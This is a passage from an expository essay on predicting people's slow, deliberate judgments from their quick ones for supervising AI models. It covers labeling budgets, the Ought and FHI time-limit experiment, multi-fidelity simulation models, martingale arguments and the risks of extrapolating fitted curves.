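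The condition also has to hold within each kind of case. Statisticians call this positivity, and Song and colleagues describe it as requiring that every subpopulation have a non-negligible chance of being labeled. If referees never finish proofs longer than 300 pages, corrections learned from short proofs may not hold for long ones, even if 5 percent of all proofs get a full review. A developer may check difficult cases more often, as long as each correction is divided by that case's probability of being checked. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses this freedom to choose, for each case, which of several predictors to pay for and the probability of collecting an expensive label, such as a clinician's review. That probability can be anything above zero, up to one.

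Dropouts are harder to handle. If judges abandon the cases on which they would have changed their minds most, the remaining verdicts are unrepresentative in a way the data don't capture. Song and colleagues show that every method they consider is then biased, including an analysis that uses only the more deliberate verdicts. Random assignment doesn't solve this unless the judges finish their cases.

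### Dividing a fixed budget

For an average, the best division of money has a simple formula. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) derives it for estimates about one kind of case, and it takes the same form for an overall average. The number of verdicts per cheap judgment should be

(σ of the prediction errors / σ of the predictions) × √(cost of a cheap judgment / cost of a verdict),

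where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. At a correlation of 0.8 the first factor is 0.3/0.4. If a verdict takes five hours and a fast judgment takes one minute, the developer should buy one verdict for every 23 fast judgments. The earlier example had one for every hundred, at a total cost of 667 hours. Spending the same hours on 124 verdicts and about 2,860 fast judgments would lower the standard error from 0.030 to 0.028, while spending them all on verdicts would give 0.043. So the mix matters much less than having some of each.

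Training a model is more complicated, because a large language model may already have learned much of what the labels are meant to add. Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested how to divide a labeling budget in that setting in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They turned standard language tasks into yes-or-no questions, including choosing a plausible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), reasoning about social situations (SocialIQA) and reading comprehension (CosmosQA). They priced correct labels at a notional $1 each and weak labels, which came from the small model Qwen-1.5 0.5B, at 10 cents. They then trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on weak labels and then on correct labels for different questions. The table gives the larger model's average accuracy on these three tasks with the best mix of labels at each budget.

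| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only weak labels worked best on a small budget, where there was too little money to train the model properly on either sort, and buying only correct labels worked best on a large one. In between, a mix was best, because the model learned roughly what the task was from the weak labels and the correct ones refined it. At $257, 90 percent of the labels were weak, but they took only about half the money. Putting two worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy from 70 to 75 percent at $65, and using the correct labels for the questions where the model's predictions were least certain raised it from 77 to 79 percent at $257.

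Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, GPT-4o-mini reached 92 percent accuracy with ten examples, the minimum for OpenAI's training service. Mallen and Belrose think this kind of training mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. That is encouraging for questions about Romney's record in Massachusetts, but it is less clear that a model already knows what Alice would conclude about kidney sales.

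The experiment may also make weak labels look more useful than they would be in a real project. The small model had learned each task from 8,000 correct labels, more than the largest budget in the table could buy, and the budgets don't include that cost. Its mistakes may differ from those of a hurried person. And since the weak and correct labels covered different questions, the larger model couldn't learn from how the two differed on the same question, as Christiano's predictors do.

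Several newer experiments compare the two sorts of label directly. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), four classifiers scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher when trained on 1,497 human labels than when trained on the same number of labels from a language model. Using 11,451 machine labels, which cost less than 70 cents to make, narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points, so a developer who couldn't afford human labels would lose only a little. A clinical study found a larger difference. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's original labels and another on recomputed labels. Both copies started at 28 percent on 50 cases labeled by physicians. Late in training, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4 percent and the copy trained on the recomputed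 labels averaged 51.9 percent. The choice of labels mattered less where the old and new ones mostly agreed.

Sometimes a small set of trusted labels can be used to generate a larger set. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a small classifier on 500 trusted preference labels, using a language model's internal activity as input, and then used the classifier to label a much larger set. Training on that larger set worked about as well as training directly on 1,000 to 2,500 trusted labels. However, any bias in the original 500 labels carries over into the rest.

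*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) makes the strongest claim for the quality of training data in reward models. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 290,000 curated pairs of answers (1.8 percent of the available pool), beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion. But its annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, so even these carefully curated labels are fast judgments compared with Alice's five-hour verdicts. The experiment supports curating data more carefully, but it provides little evidence about the value of hours of thought.

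A judgment can also be cheap because it answers an easier question. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use experts who can't pick the right answer but can rule out a wrong one in their own field. A cardiologist might know that a patient's illness isn't a heart condition without knowing what it is. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of four-option questions correctly, and the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. Estimating the model's accuracy then takes 3.5 of these labels to match the precision of one ordinary label. This could still save money when finding someone who knows the full answer is very expensive.

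Summary ratings are often worse value than detailed ones. *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?* (2026) studies labels that record only a weighted average of K separate ratings. If summary and detailed labels are equally noisy and the weights are equal, the paper's rule implies that a summary is worth buying only when a detailed label costs more than K² times as much. For an overall score that averages five qualities, the detailed label would have to cost more than 25 times as much.

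### The same problem with simulations

Engineers faced this problem with computer simulations well before anyone applied it to human judgment. A detailed simulation of an oil reservoir may be too slow to run for every design, while a coarser version is quick but less accurate. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, combined a few runs of the detailed version with many runs of the coarse one. Le Gratiet (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of hierarchical multi-fidelity codes*, writes their model as

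Z_t(x) = ρ Z_{t−1}(x) + δ_t(x),

where Z_t(x) is the output of the simulation at level t for input x, ρ here is a scale factor (no longer a correlation), and δ_t is a correction that varies with the input. Both Z and δ are modeled as Gaussian processes, a flexible way of fitting a surface that also estimates its own uncertainty, which is greater far from the inputs that have been run. Fitting δ_t requires runs at level t, so a level that nobody has ever run is as much out of reach here as a verdict with ε = 0.

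Evans's imaginary numbers for Alice illustrate the formula. Fitting a straight line from her nine-minute answers to her careful verdicts on the four claims gives ρ ≈ 1.14 and an average correction of about −17 points. Her 25 percent on Romney becomes a forecast of 11 percent, closer to her final 0. Her 0 percent on Sharia law becomes −17 percent, which is impossible, so a real model would need a scale that keeps probabilities between 0 and 100 percent. Estimating how δ varies between subjects would also take far more than four claims.

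The model's main assumption is that once the coarse output for an input is known, coarse outputs for other inputs don't help predict the detailed output for that input. This fits simulations better than people. Alice's quick answers on other political claims might reveal which party she supports, and therefore which of her answers are likely to change when she reads the evidence. Le Gratiet also assumes that outputs are observed without error. A deterministic simulator gives the same output each time it runs on the same input, but Alice could answer 40 percent on Monday and 55 percent on Thursday with no new information. A model that treated both answers as exact would be fitting changes in her mood.

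## The Ought and FHI experiment on predicting slow judgments

Ought and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had to collect their own data, because existing datasets recorded only one judgment per person and case. Film reviews, court verdicts and referees' scores for academic papers are slow judgments, but nobody had recorded what the same people thought at first. The time spent on each judgment was usually unknown too. Evans and colleagues pointed out that a referee might have read a paper for two hours or ten minutes before scoring it.

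The team ran a pilot, which Evans presented in 2017, and then a main study with different participants and time limits. Both used the same two tasks, in which people answered with a probability. In the estimation task, they judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is under 371 miles, and were not supposed to look anything up. In the political task, they judged whether a public statement was true and could search the web. PolitiFact's fact-checkers supplied the correct answers for the political task.

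### The pilot

For each task, Evans and his collaborators recruited 250 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and screened out those who failed a reasoning test. Each task had 500 questions, split equally between true and false. Participants answered each question they saw four times, with a longer time limit each time. The limits were cumulative, so an answer at 320 seconds drew on everything the person had done in the first 80.

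| | Estimation | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits | 5, 20, 80, 320 s | 20, 60, 180, 540 s |
| Accuracy at the shortest limit | 59% | 56% |
| Accuracy at the longest limit | 79% | 65% |
| Changed sides in the second, third and fourth periods | 13%, 13%, 6% | 12%, 11%, 5% |

Accuracy here is the share of answers on the correct side of 50 percent, and an answer changes sides when it crosses 50 percent from one period to the next. More time clearly helped with estimation and helped less with politics.

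People also became much more confident with time. In the estimation task, most answers were 50 percent after five seconds and 0 or 100 percent by the end. Participants' bonuses depended on squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Answering 50 percent to everything gives a squared error of 0.25. Someone who always answers 0 or 100 percent has a squared error equal to the share of questions they get wrong, so they must be right more than 75 percent of the time to do better. At the pilot's final accuracies, complete confidence would give 0.21 on estimation but 0.35 on political claims. Participants weren't quite that confident, but their results followed a similar pattern. Squared error tended to fall with time on estimation, mainly among the more accurate participants, and to rise on political claims. Even the most accurate fifth of participants stopped improving on political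 claims after about 200 seconds.

The decline in changes of mind may not mean that judgments were settling, because most participants used far less than the time available, especially in the later periods. Someone who stops working after two minutes will give the same answer at three minutes and at nine, even if more research would have changed it.

The pilot also tested how well models predicted the correct answer (or the fact-checkers' verdict), rather than the participant's own slow judgment. Evans compared two mixes of judgments with the same total cost of human work. One had about ten of the quickest judgments for every slower one, and the other had about two. He concluded that giving people time to calculate or do research helped the models.

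### The main study

For the main study, the team replaced the paid Mechanical Turk workers with volunteers, recruited through social media, who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. The team had struggled to design payments that discouraged workers both from answering 50 percent to everything and from looking up the answers to estimation questions. Some of the pilot's 20-point gain in accuracy on estimation might therefore have come from workers looking up answers.

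Volunteers answered each question three times. For estimation questions, they had 15 seconds for a fast judgment, another 60 for a medium one and another 180 for a slow one. For political statements, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers collected 18,577 judgments from 619 people on 2,379 estimation questions, and 7,974 judgments from 594 people on 1,769 political statements.

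The data were sparse despite these large totals. If a third of the judgments in each task were slow, there were about 2.6 slow judgments per estimation question and 1.5 per political statement. In the pilot, an average of 11 people had answered each estimation question and an average of seven each political one. Half the volunteers in the main study answered five questions or fewer, which is too few to reveal much about how any one of them thinks.

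### How the models predicted slow judgments

The researchers set aside a random sample of slow judgments as a test set and trained several models on the rest of the data. To imitate a developer who can collect only a few slow judgments, they also hid many of the slow judgments in the training data. Under light masking, 60 percent of the question-and-person pairs kept only the fast judgment, 30 percent kept the fast and medium ones, and 10 percent kept all three. Under heavy masking, the shares were 90, 7 and 3 percent.

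Two of the models came from collaborative filtering, the technique a film site uses to guess one viewer's ratings from other viewers' ratings. These models use a grid of people and questions, with no place for time, so the researchers treated Alice at 15 seconds and Alice at 255 seconds as two different people. The k-nearest-neighbors model (KNN) finds the people whose answers are most similar to Alice's and averages their answers to the question being predicted. The singular value decomposition model (SVD) fits a short list of numbers to each person and each question, so that combining a person's list with a question's list roughly reproduces the known answers. It then combines the lists in the same way to predict the missing answers.

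Neural collaborative filtering also learns a list of numbers for each person and each question, but passes them through a neural network that produces the fast, medium and slow judgments together. A linear version requires the three judgments to change at a constant rate. Hierarchical linear regression pools everyone's answers to a question, ignoring who gave them, and fits a line to how they change with thinking time. It is hierarchical because it relies more on the general pattern across questions when a question has few answers.

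The researchers added two "clairvoyant" models that had access to the correct answers. The first predicts that everyone will give the correct answer with complete confidence. The second, Clairvoyant Mean, predicts the average response to true questions if the question is true, and the average response to false questions if it is false. The table gives each model's mean squared error in predicting people's slow judgments, so lower is better.

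| Model | Estimation, no masking | Estimation, light | Estimation, heavy | Political, no masking | Political, light | Political, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Linear neural filtering | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Neural filtering | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
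| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Clairvoyant Mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

Hierarchical regression did best without masking, with an error of 0.098 on estimation and 0.123 on political claims, compared with 0.138 and 0.137 for always predicting 50 percent. Taking square roots gives a typical miss of 31 percentage points on estimation and 35 on political claims, compared with 37 on both for the constant guess. The researchers had expected the neural models to do well because they used people, questions and time together, but on estimation these models barely beat the constant guess, if at all.

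The results under heavy masking are more encouraging. The best errors were 0.112 on estimation and 0.127 on political claims, so the models kept roughly two thirds of their improvement over the constant guess with only 3 percent of the slow judgments. If everyone used their full time, collecting the heavily masked data would take about a tenth as long as collecting all of it. Evans and colleagues did not report how well a model would do if the developer used that time to collect only slow judgments, so the results don't show that collecting fast judgments was a better use of it.

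The test set's design also limits what the results can show about fast judgments. For each slow judgment in the test set, the researchers removed the same person's medium judgment from the training data, and they removed the fast one 80 percent of the time. In most test cases, the model therefore had to predict a person's slow judgment from other people's answers or from that person's answers to other questions. The researchers also left out a simple baseline, the *no-change forecast*, which predicts that a person's slow judgment will be the same as their most recent earlier one. Ought has published the data and code, so someone could still calculate this baseline.

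The training data included slow judgments under every condition, even when it was heavily masked. People made these judgments at the longest time budget, about four minutes for estimation and eight for political claims. The study therefore did not test whether models can extrapolate to a longer budget than those in their training data. Testing this would have required hiding every slow judgment from the models and predicting them from the fast and medium ones alone.

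### What knowing the truth adds

The first clairvoyant model predicted slow judgments much less accurately than a constant guess of 50 percent. It used the correct answers as its predictions, but people were often unsure or wrong, so predicting 100 percent for every true statement was much too high. The model's error is therefore also the volunteers' own squared error on the questions. After up to eight minutes of research, their squared error was 0.242 on political claims, where answering 50 percent to everything would have given 0.25, and 0.216 on estimation. Together with the errors for the constant guess, these figures imply that slow judgments were on average only 15 to 17 percentage points closer to the truth than 50 percent.

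Clairvoyant Mean makes better use of the same information, and its error of 0.112 on political claims was lower than that of any ordinary model. Evans and colleagues therefore suggested that a language model good at working out the truth would improve the predictions. They tried several language models on the question texts but had too few questions to train them without overfitting (fitting accidental features of the training examples). Language models have improved greatly since 2018, so trying this again would be an obvious step.

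On estimation, though, hierarchical regression did better than Clairvoyant Mean (0.098 against 0.111) without using the correct answers. Other people's answers to a question were more useful than the correct answer, presumably because they also showed which questions were confusing. Predicting slow judgments well therefore requires predicting the mistakes people make even when they are careful.

### The researchers' diagnosis

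Evans and colleagues called their dataset "problematic" and gave three main reasons. The first was that fast and slow judgments were too similar. Slow judgments were more accurate on average, but by less than the team had hoped. Many people began near 50 percent, so their early answers didn't show which way they would move, and confident early answers tended not to change. The researchers recommended tasks that need more thought and research, where each bit of work improves the answer a little. People are unlikely to keep working if they expect no benefit.

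The researchers also couldn't separate differences between people from noise. They ranked volunteers by performance on a random half of the estimation data, then checked how the same people did on the other half. The best two thirds might all have been equally skilled. Collaborative filtering depends on lasting differences between people, so it had little to learn from. The researchers suggested collecting many more answers per person, adding practice questions and removing ambiguous ones.

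Part of this problem was that a probability about a true-or-false question carries little information. Participants all gave answers of 95 to 100 percent on easy questions and 50 to 55 percent on hard ones. A rating on a longer scale or a written review would reveal more, though it would be harder to predict. Questions about preferences could also reveal differences between people. The team had tried one, asking researchers how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

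The third problem was that each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the models to learn to recognize a difficult question from its wording. Without that ability, a model can predict little about a question nobody has answered. The researchers proposed collecting millions of questions, mostly with fast judgments, or choosing a task that existing language models already handled well. They also wanted to record how people deliberate, including their written reasoning and web searches.

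### Designing a better collection

The choice of time limits may explain some of the similarity between fast and slow judgments. In the pilot, the longest limit was 64 times the shortest for estimation and 27 times the shortest for political claims. In the main study, the ratios were only 17 and 16. A new study could use limits of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes. These would cover everything from a quick reaction to more than four hours of work, although few people would do this for many cases. Stopping most cases early, at random, could save time. It might also improve the early answers, since people who know they will get more time have less reason to think hard about their first answer.

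Asking the same person at every budget lets researchers see how that person's judgment changes, but an early answer may affect later ones. If different people answer at each budget, researchers can measure how the average judgment changes but can't tell who would have changed their mind.

In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) measured this effect by combining the two designs. Participants judged whether news headlines were accurate within seven seconds, while holding a pattern of dots in memory, and then judged them again with no time limit. A separate group answered only once, with no time limit. The second answers separated true headlines from false ones better than the first, but for politically neutral headlines they were still worse than the separate group's answers. On the study's statistical scale, rethinking closed only about 60 percent of the gap between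 the first answers and the separate group's.

Bago and colleagues found similar anchoring on headlines that went against a participant's politics, but not on headlines that fit those politics. The statistical evidence for anchoring is fairly weak, and it comes from yes-or-no answers given moments apart. Still, a model trained on repeated judgments might learn to predict verdicts that people hold partly because they had to answer early. A developer could check for this by having some people give only the slow judgment.

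In both studies, a "slow" judgment could come from someone who had stopped after 30 seconds. It is still safer to compare people by their randomly assigned time limits, and to record the time they used as additional information, because people choose when to stop. They may finish easy questions quickly and give up on hopeless ones, so comparing short and long efforts would partly compare different kinds of questions.

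*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a practical way to record both time and reasoning. Each of 21 evaluators judged 100 items in each of two datasets. The researchers logged activity on the page and removed idle pauses longer than 30 seconds, which left a little under a minute of active work per judgment. Evaluators then spent about five more minutes explaining their reasoning aloud. The logging took no extra time, but the spoken explanations made each item take about six times as long to collect. A hundred items per person is far more than most of Ought's volunteers answered. Because evaluators explained their judgments afterward, they may have misremembered how they reached them.

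### Later records of repeated judgments

Ought has discontinued the app it used to collect the data, and no later public dataset seems to repeat the design with time budgets of hours or days. Several newer datasets record judgments before and after some deliberation. *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning* (Nighojkar, Moydinboyev et al., 2025) reports a two-phase survey that collected intuitive and deliberate answers to reasoning questions with six possible responses. The researchers used language models to predict what share of people would choose each response, and found that prompting the models with different personalities helped. Predicting these shares resembles predicting the distribution of verdicts discussed earlier, but it doesn't show how an individual's answer will change, and the researchers had observed both the intuitive and the deliberate answers.

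Other studies give people more information instead of just more time. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) published 507 human judgments of scientific and technological claims, with each judge's answer and confidence before and after getting the extra information. In the debate condition, judges read an exchange between two AI systems arguing for opposite answers, and their accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent. Accuracy started low because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve. Judges who were less confident at the start gained more from debate, which fits the earlier finding that confident first answers rarely change. Each person judged only one debate, so we can't tell from these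 data whether some people change their minds more readily than others.

Deliberation can make judgments more or less accurate, depending on the kind of help judges receive. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges' squared error fell from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate but rose from 0.266 to 0.335 after a conversation with a single adviser, although both groups received new information. A developer comparing budgets of time or reading therefore has to keep the type of help constant. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also compares judges' first and last probabilities, in debates that ran for several rounds.

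Deliberative polls survey members of the public on policy questions before and after group discussion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) draws on four large American polls covering 65 proposals. These questions are closer to the preference-based judgments that Evans wanted to predict, but participants typically answer only twice. In the events described in *Beyond Polarization* (2026), they answered before receiving the briefing materials and again after the final plenary session, so the difference combines the effects of reading, discussion and hearing from experts. Some events had a control group that took both surveys without deliberating, which helps to separate these effects from ordinary drift in opinion.

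A 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors surveyed its panel more than twice. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used it in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* to test whether language models could stand in for the participants, which would make repeated judgments very cheap to collect. They built simulated citizens from the first survey responses of 498 real people. The simulated panel matched neither the real panel's initial opinions nor the way those opinions changed between surveys. In separate tests on other policy questions, many simulated citizens changed sides during discussion, but in five of the six models the groups' final opinions were nearly the same whether or not the participants could see one another's arguments. Asking the main model's simulated citizens the same question again, without any discussion, changed 16 percent of their answers.

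## Fitting a curve through the budgets and reading off its limit

A developer with judgments made after one, four and sixteen minutes of thought can plot them against time, fit a smooth curve and read off the level at which it flattens. This works only if judgments move in a predictable direction as people think for longer. A rational judge's probabilities shouldn't move predictably, although other quantities, such as the share of people who approve of an answer, can.

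### Why a coherent judge's probabilities don't drift

Suppose Alice gives Romney's claim 25 percent after nine minutes and is about to open a budget document. She thinks the document is equally likely to support him or contradict him. It would raise her probability to 45 percent in one case and lower it to 5 percent in the other, and the average of the two is 25 percent, which is where she already is. This is no accident. If e stands for the document supporting Romney, the rules of probability require that

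Pr(claim) = Pr(claim | e) Pr(e) + Pr(claim | not e) Pr(not e).

The left side is Alice's present probability. The right side is the average of her possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expected to be at 10 percent on average after reading, she would have reason to lower her answer now. The same argument works for any number of possible discoveries. Writing p(t) for her probability at time t, for any later time s,

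E[p(s), given what Alice knows at t] = p(t).

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. It has a direct consequence for prediction. If someone forecasts p(s) with a number f, using only what Alice knows at t, the expected squared error is

Var(p(s)) + (p(t) − f)²,

which is smallest when f = p(t). The no-change forecast is therefore the best one available, and no curve through Alice's past answers can improve on it.

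A predictor can do better only by exploiting a predictable bias in Alice's judgments or using information she lacks. Suppose she starts at 50 percent on a hundred claims, half of them true, and research moves her to 80 percent on half of the claims and 20 percent on the rest. These later probabilities are accurate, so 80 percent of the claims in the higher group are true. Her average over all the claims is still 50 percent. But 40 of the 50 true claims are now at 80 percent and ten are at 20 percent, so her average on the true claims is 68 percent. A predictor given the true answers in advance could have forecast that 18-point rise.

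This derivation covers learning new facts, but not thinking through the ones Alice already has. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) proves a similar result for reasoners who learn by thinking alone. Their logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as it computes more. The probabilities work like market prices, and by definition, no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk. If the prices of some recognizable class of statements kept rising predictably, a trader could profit by buying early and selling later. The paper shows that the difference between the program's probability on day n and the probability it expects to give on a chosen later day shrinks to zero as n grows.

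That guarantee concerns the long run, so it allows predictable drift early on. People aren't logical inductors either, and their drift may be large enough to exploit. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a test, which its authors apply to the reasoning of language models. It fits a straight line,

later change = β₀ + β₁ × earlier probability.

A rational reasoner would have a slope β₁ of zero. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) interprets a positive slope as entrenchment, in which beliefs move further in the direction they already lean, and a negative slope as over-reaction. If a developer found that β₀ = 0.15 and β₁ = −0.3 for Alice, they would forecast 78 percent from an answer of 90 percent.

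Random variation in Alice's answers can also produce a negative slope. If she says 60 percent on a day when she would usually say 50, her next answer will probably be lower, even if she hasn't thought any more about it. *LLM sequential decision making* reduces this problem by using an even earlier belief, which doesn't share that random error, to estimate the slope.

The rising squared error on political claims in Evans's pilot hints at real bias. If people's probabilities were accurate at every stage, more information could not increase their expected squared error. The participants probably became confident faster than their evidence justified. A model could learn to predict this growing confidence, but it would still need to predict whether each person would move toward judging a claim true or false.

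### What can have a trend

Average accuracy can rise with time even if nobody's probabilities drift, since better-informed people are right more often. Confidence can rise too. Alice may be sure that she will end up near 0 or 100 percent but have no idea which.

Approval rates can also move predictably, because approval is a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a rater approves any answer he thinks is more likely right than wrong. If he is 60 percent confident in each of a hundred answers, he approves them all. If his confidence is accurate, careful checking shows that 60 are right, so his approval rate falls from 100 to 60 percent, while the average probability he gives of an answer being right stays at 60 percent. If he had started with 40 percent confidence in each, his approval rate would have risen from zero to 40 percent.

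A developer can therefore fit a curve to accuracy or approval without assuming that the judges are irrational. But a forecast that approval will fall to 60 percent doesn't identify which answers will lose approval.

### Curves that level off

Psychologists have long fitted curves to accuracy against response time. Wickelgren argued in 1977 for measuring the whole curve, which he expected to have an initial delay at chance performance, a steep rise and a ceiling at long response times, according to *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task*. The usual formula is an exponential approach to a limit. Baek and Park (2023), in *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions*, give it for a choice between two options:

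accuracy at time t = 0.5 + λ(1 − e^(−γ(t − δ))) for t > δ, and 0.5 before that.

Here δ is the initial delay, γ is the speed of improvement and 0.5 + λ is the limit. If λ = 0.4, γ = 2 per second and δ = 0.3 seconds, accuracy is 80 percent after one second and approaches 90 percent with more time.

Trials in these experiments last seconds, so researchers can include response times long enough for accuracy to stop improving. Even so, Baek and Park say a conventional design needs six to eight response times, with about 100 trials at each. Their earlier method needed only 50 to 150 trials, but its estimates were biased when accuracy was near 100 percent. If the longest budget is sixteen minutes per judgment, 100 trials at that budget alone would take one person about 27 hours.

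The other common choice is a power law plus a constant,

y(t) = L − A t^(−α),

where L is the limit. With the exponential curve, each extra minute closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. With the power law, each multiplication of the time does so. If α is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the time halves the gap. The power law approaches its limit much more slowly, so it leaves more room for change beyond the longest observed budget.

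A group's curve may also have a different shape from the curves of the people in it. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) describes a long debate in psychology over cases in which individuals improve exponentially but their average looks like a power law. Suppose the gap between each judge's current verdict and their limit shrinks exponentially at a constant rate, and the rates are exponentially distributed across judges with a mean of 1 per hour. The average gap left after t hours is then 1/(1 + t) of the original, which is a power law. After nine hours, a tenth of the gap remains on average, although more than three quarters of the judges have closed at least 90 percent of theirs. The group's curve could therefore badly mislead a developer who wants to estimate Alice's limit. *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism*, which measured how quickly people judge whether sentences are acceptable,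 fitted a separate curve for each participant to limit this distortion.

### Three curves through the same points

Suppose 40 percent of raters approve of an unusual answer after one minute, 50 percent after four minutes and 55 percent after sixteen. Let k count the fourfold increases in time, so that k is 0, 1 and 2 at these budgets. Three quite different curves fit the data exactly:

- a levelling curve, 0.60 − 0.20(0.5^k)
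- a parabola, 0.40 + 0.125k − 0.025k²
- a harmonic curve, 0.40 + 0.10(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), with nothing added at k = 0.

The table extends them, with approval capped at 0 and 1.

| Curve | 16 min | 64 min | 17 hours | 6 months | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.594 | 0.600 | 0.60 |
| Parabola | 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic | 0.55 | 0.583 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 1 |

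Each is easy to explain. Raters might slowly come to see the answer's merits until only committed opponents are left. They might instead start to find a subtle flaw after an hour. Or each fourfold increase in time might always persuade some more people, though fewer each time.

Choosing the simplest formula doesn't settle the matter. The harmonic curve has two adjustable numbers and the other two have three each, yet the harmonic curve is the one whose limit is unanimous approval. The levelling curve is a power law, equal to 0.60 − 0.20/√t with t in minutes. Wickelgren's exponential approach would also fit the same three points, with a limit of 0.551, which implies that raters had almost stopped changing their minds by sixteen minutes.

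Predicting a verdict at a finite budget is safer than predicting the limit. The levelling and harmonic curves differ by about 8 points at six months but by 40 points in the limit. The harmonic curve reaches 1 only after 227 fourfold increases in the budget, which would take far longer than the age of the universe, so a developer can't use its limit to predict what any actual rater would think.

Collecting more data would separate the curves only slowly. At 64 minutes, all three are within about 3 points of one another. At 17 hours, the parabola is easy to rule out, but distinguishing the levelling curve from the harmonic one with reasonable confidence would take about 800 judgments of 17 hours each.

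### How noise affects the limit

So far the three approval rates have been exact. If each comes from 400 independent judgments, its standard error is about √(0.25/400) = 0.025. Suppose the developer somehow knows that the levelling formula is right and only has to estimate its numbers. Writing y₀, y₁ and y₂ for the three approval rates, the limit is

L = y₀ + (y₁ − y₀)² / [(y₁ − y₀) − (y₂ − y₁)].

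The table shows what happens to L when one approval rate moves by a single standard error.

| Approval rate that moves | Limit if it is 0.025 lower | Limit if it is 0.025 higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 minute | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 4 minutes | No limit | 0.56 |
| 16 minutes | 0.53 | 0.80 |

The trouble comes from the denominator, which measures how much the rise in approval slows. Approval rises by 0.10 and then by 0.05, so the slowdown is 0.05, but its standard error is about 0.06. If the developer repeated the whole experiment, the data would show no slowdown about one time in five, and the formula would then give no limit.

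The variance of the estimated limit is roughly 33 times that of each approval rate, so its standard error is about 0.14. Reducing that to 0.025 would take roughly 13,000 judgments at each budget. If a developer instead spread the budgets out, with 400 judgments each at 1, 16 and 256 minutes, the standard error would fall to about 0.05. This would take about 1,820 hours of work, whereas extra judgments at the original budgets would give the same precision in about 1,170 hours. The longer budgets are still probably the better choice, because they also test whether the levelling formula holds beyond sixteen minutes.

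So far, this section has considered one answer with hundreds of raters. A reward model has to score many answers, each with only a few judgments. With five raters per budget, the standard error of each approval rate is about 0.22, which is too large to fit a separate curve to each answer. The developer would have to pool similar answers and assume that their approval rates change in similar ways.

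### Evidence from scaling laws and learning curves

AI developers often face the same problem when they forecast a large model's performance from the results of smaller ones. A scaling law describes how a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls as developers train it with more computing power or data. The most common formula is a power law plus a constant, where the constant is the loss that no amount of training would remove.

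Curves that fit the same data almost equally well can have very different limits. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 results from models trained on computer code. One formula had an average error of 1.03 percent and levelled off at a loss of about 0.22. The other had an average error of 0.82 percent and tended to zero, which implies no limit on performance.

The same problem arises within a single formula. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for curves that fit the data almost equally well but give different forecasts. In an artificial dataset, two power-law curves had fitting errors within 1 percent of the lowest possible. At 300 times the observed range, their forecasts of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four real datasets, the curve from the standard fitting procedure differed from others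 that fitted at least as well by factors of 14 to 146. For judgments observed up to sixteen minutes, 300 times the range would be 80 hours.

These factors partly reflect a poor search for the best curve, since the standard procedure's fitting errors on the real datasets were 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. They may also overstate the disagreement for someone who wants to predict the loss itself, because when a curve is nearly flat, a small change in loss corresponds to a very large change in computing power. Similarly, two forecasts of approval could be close at every budget and still imply very different budgets for reaching 59 percent approval.

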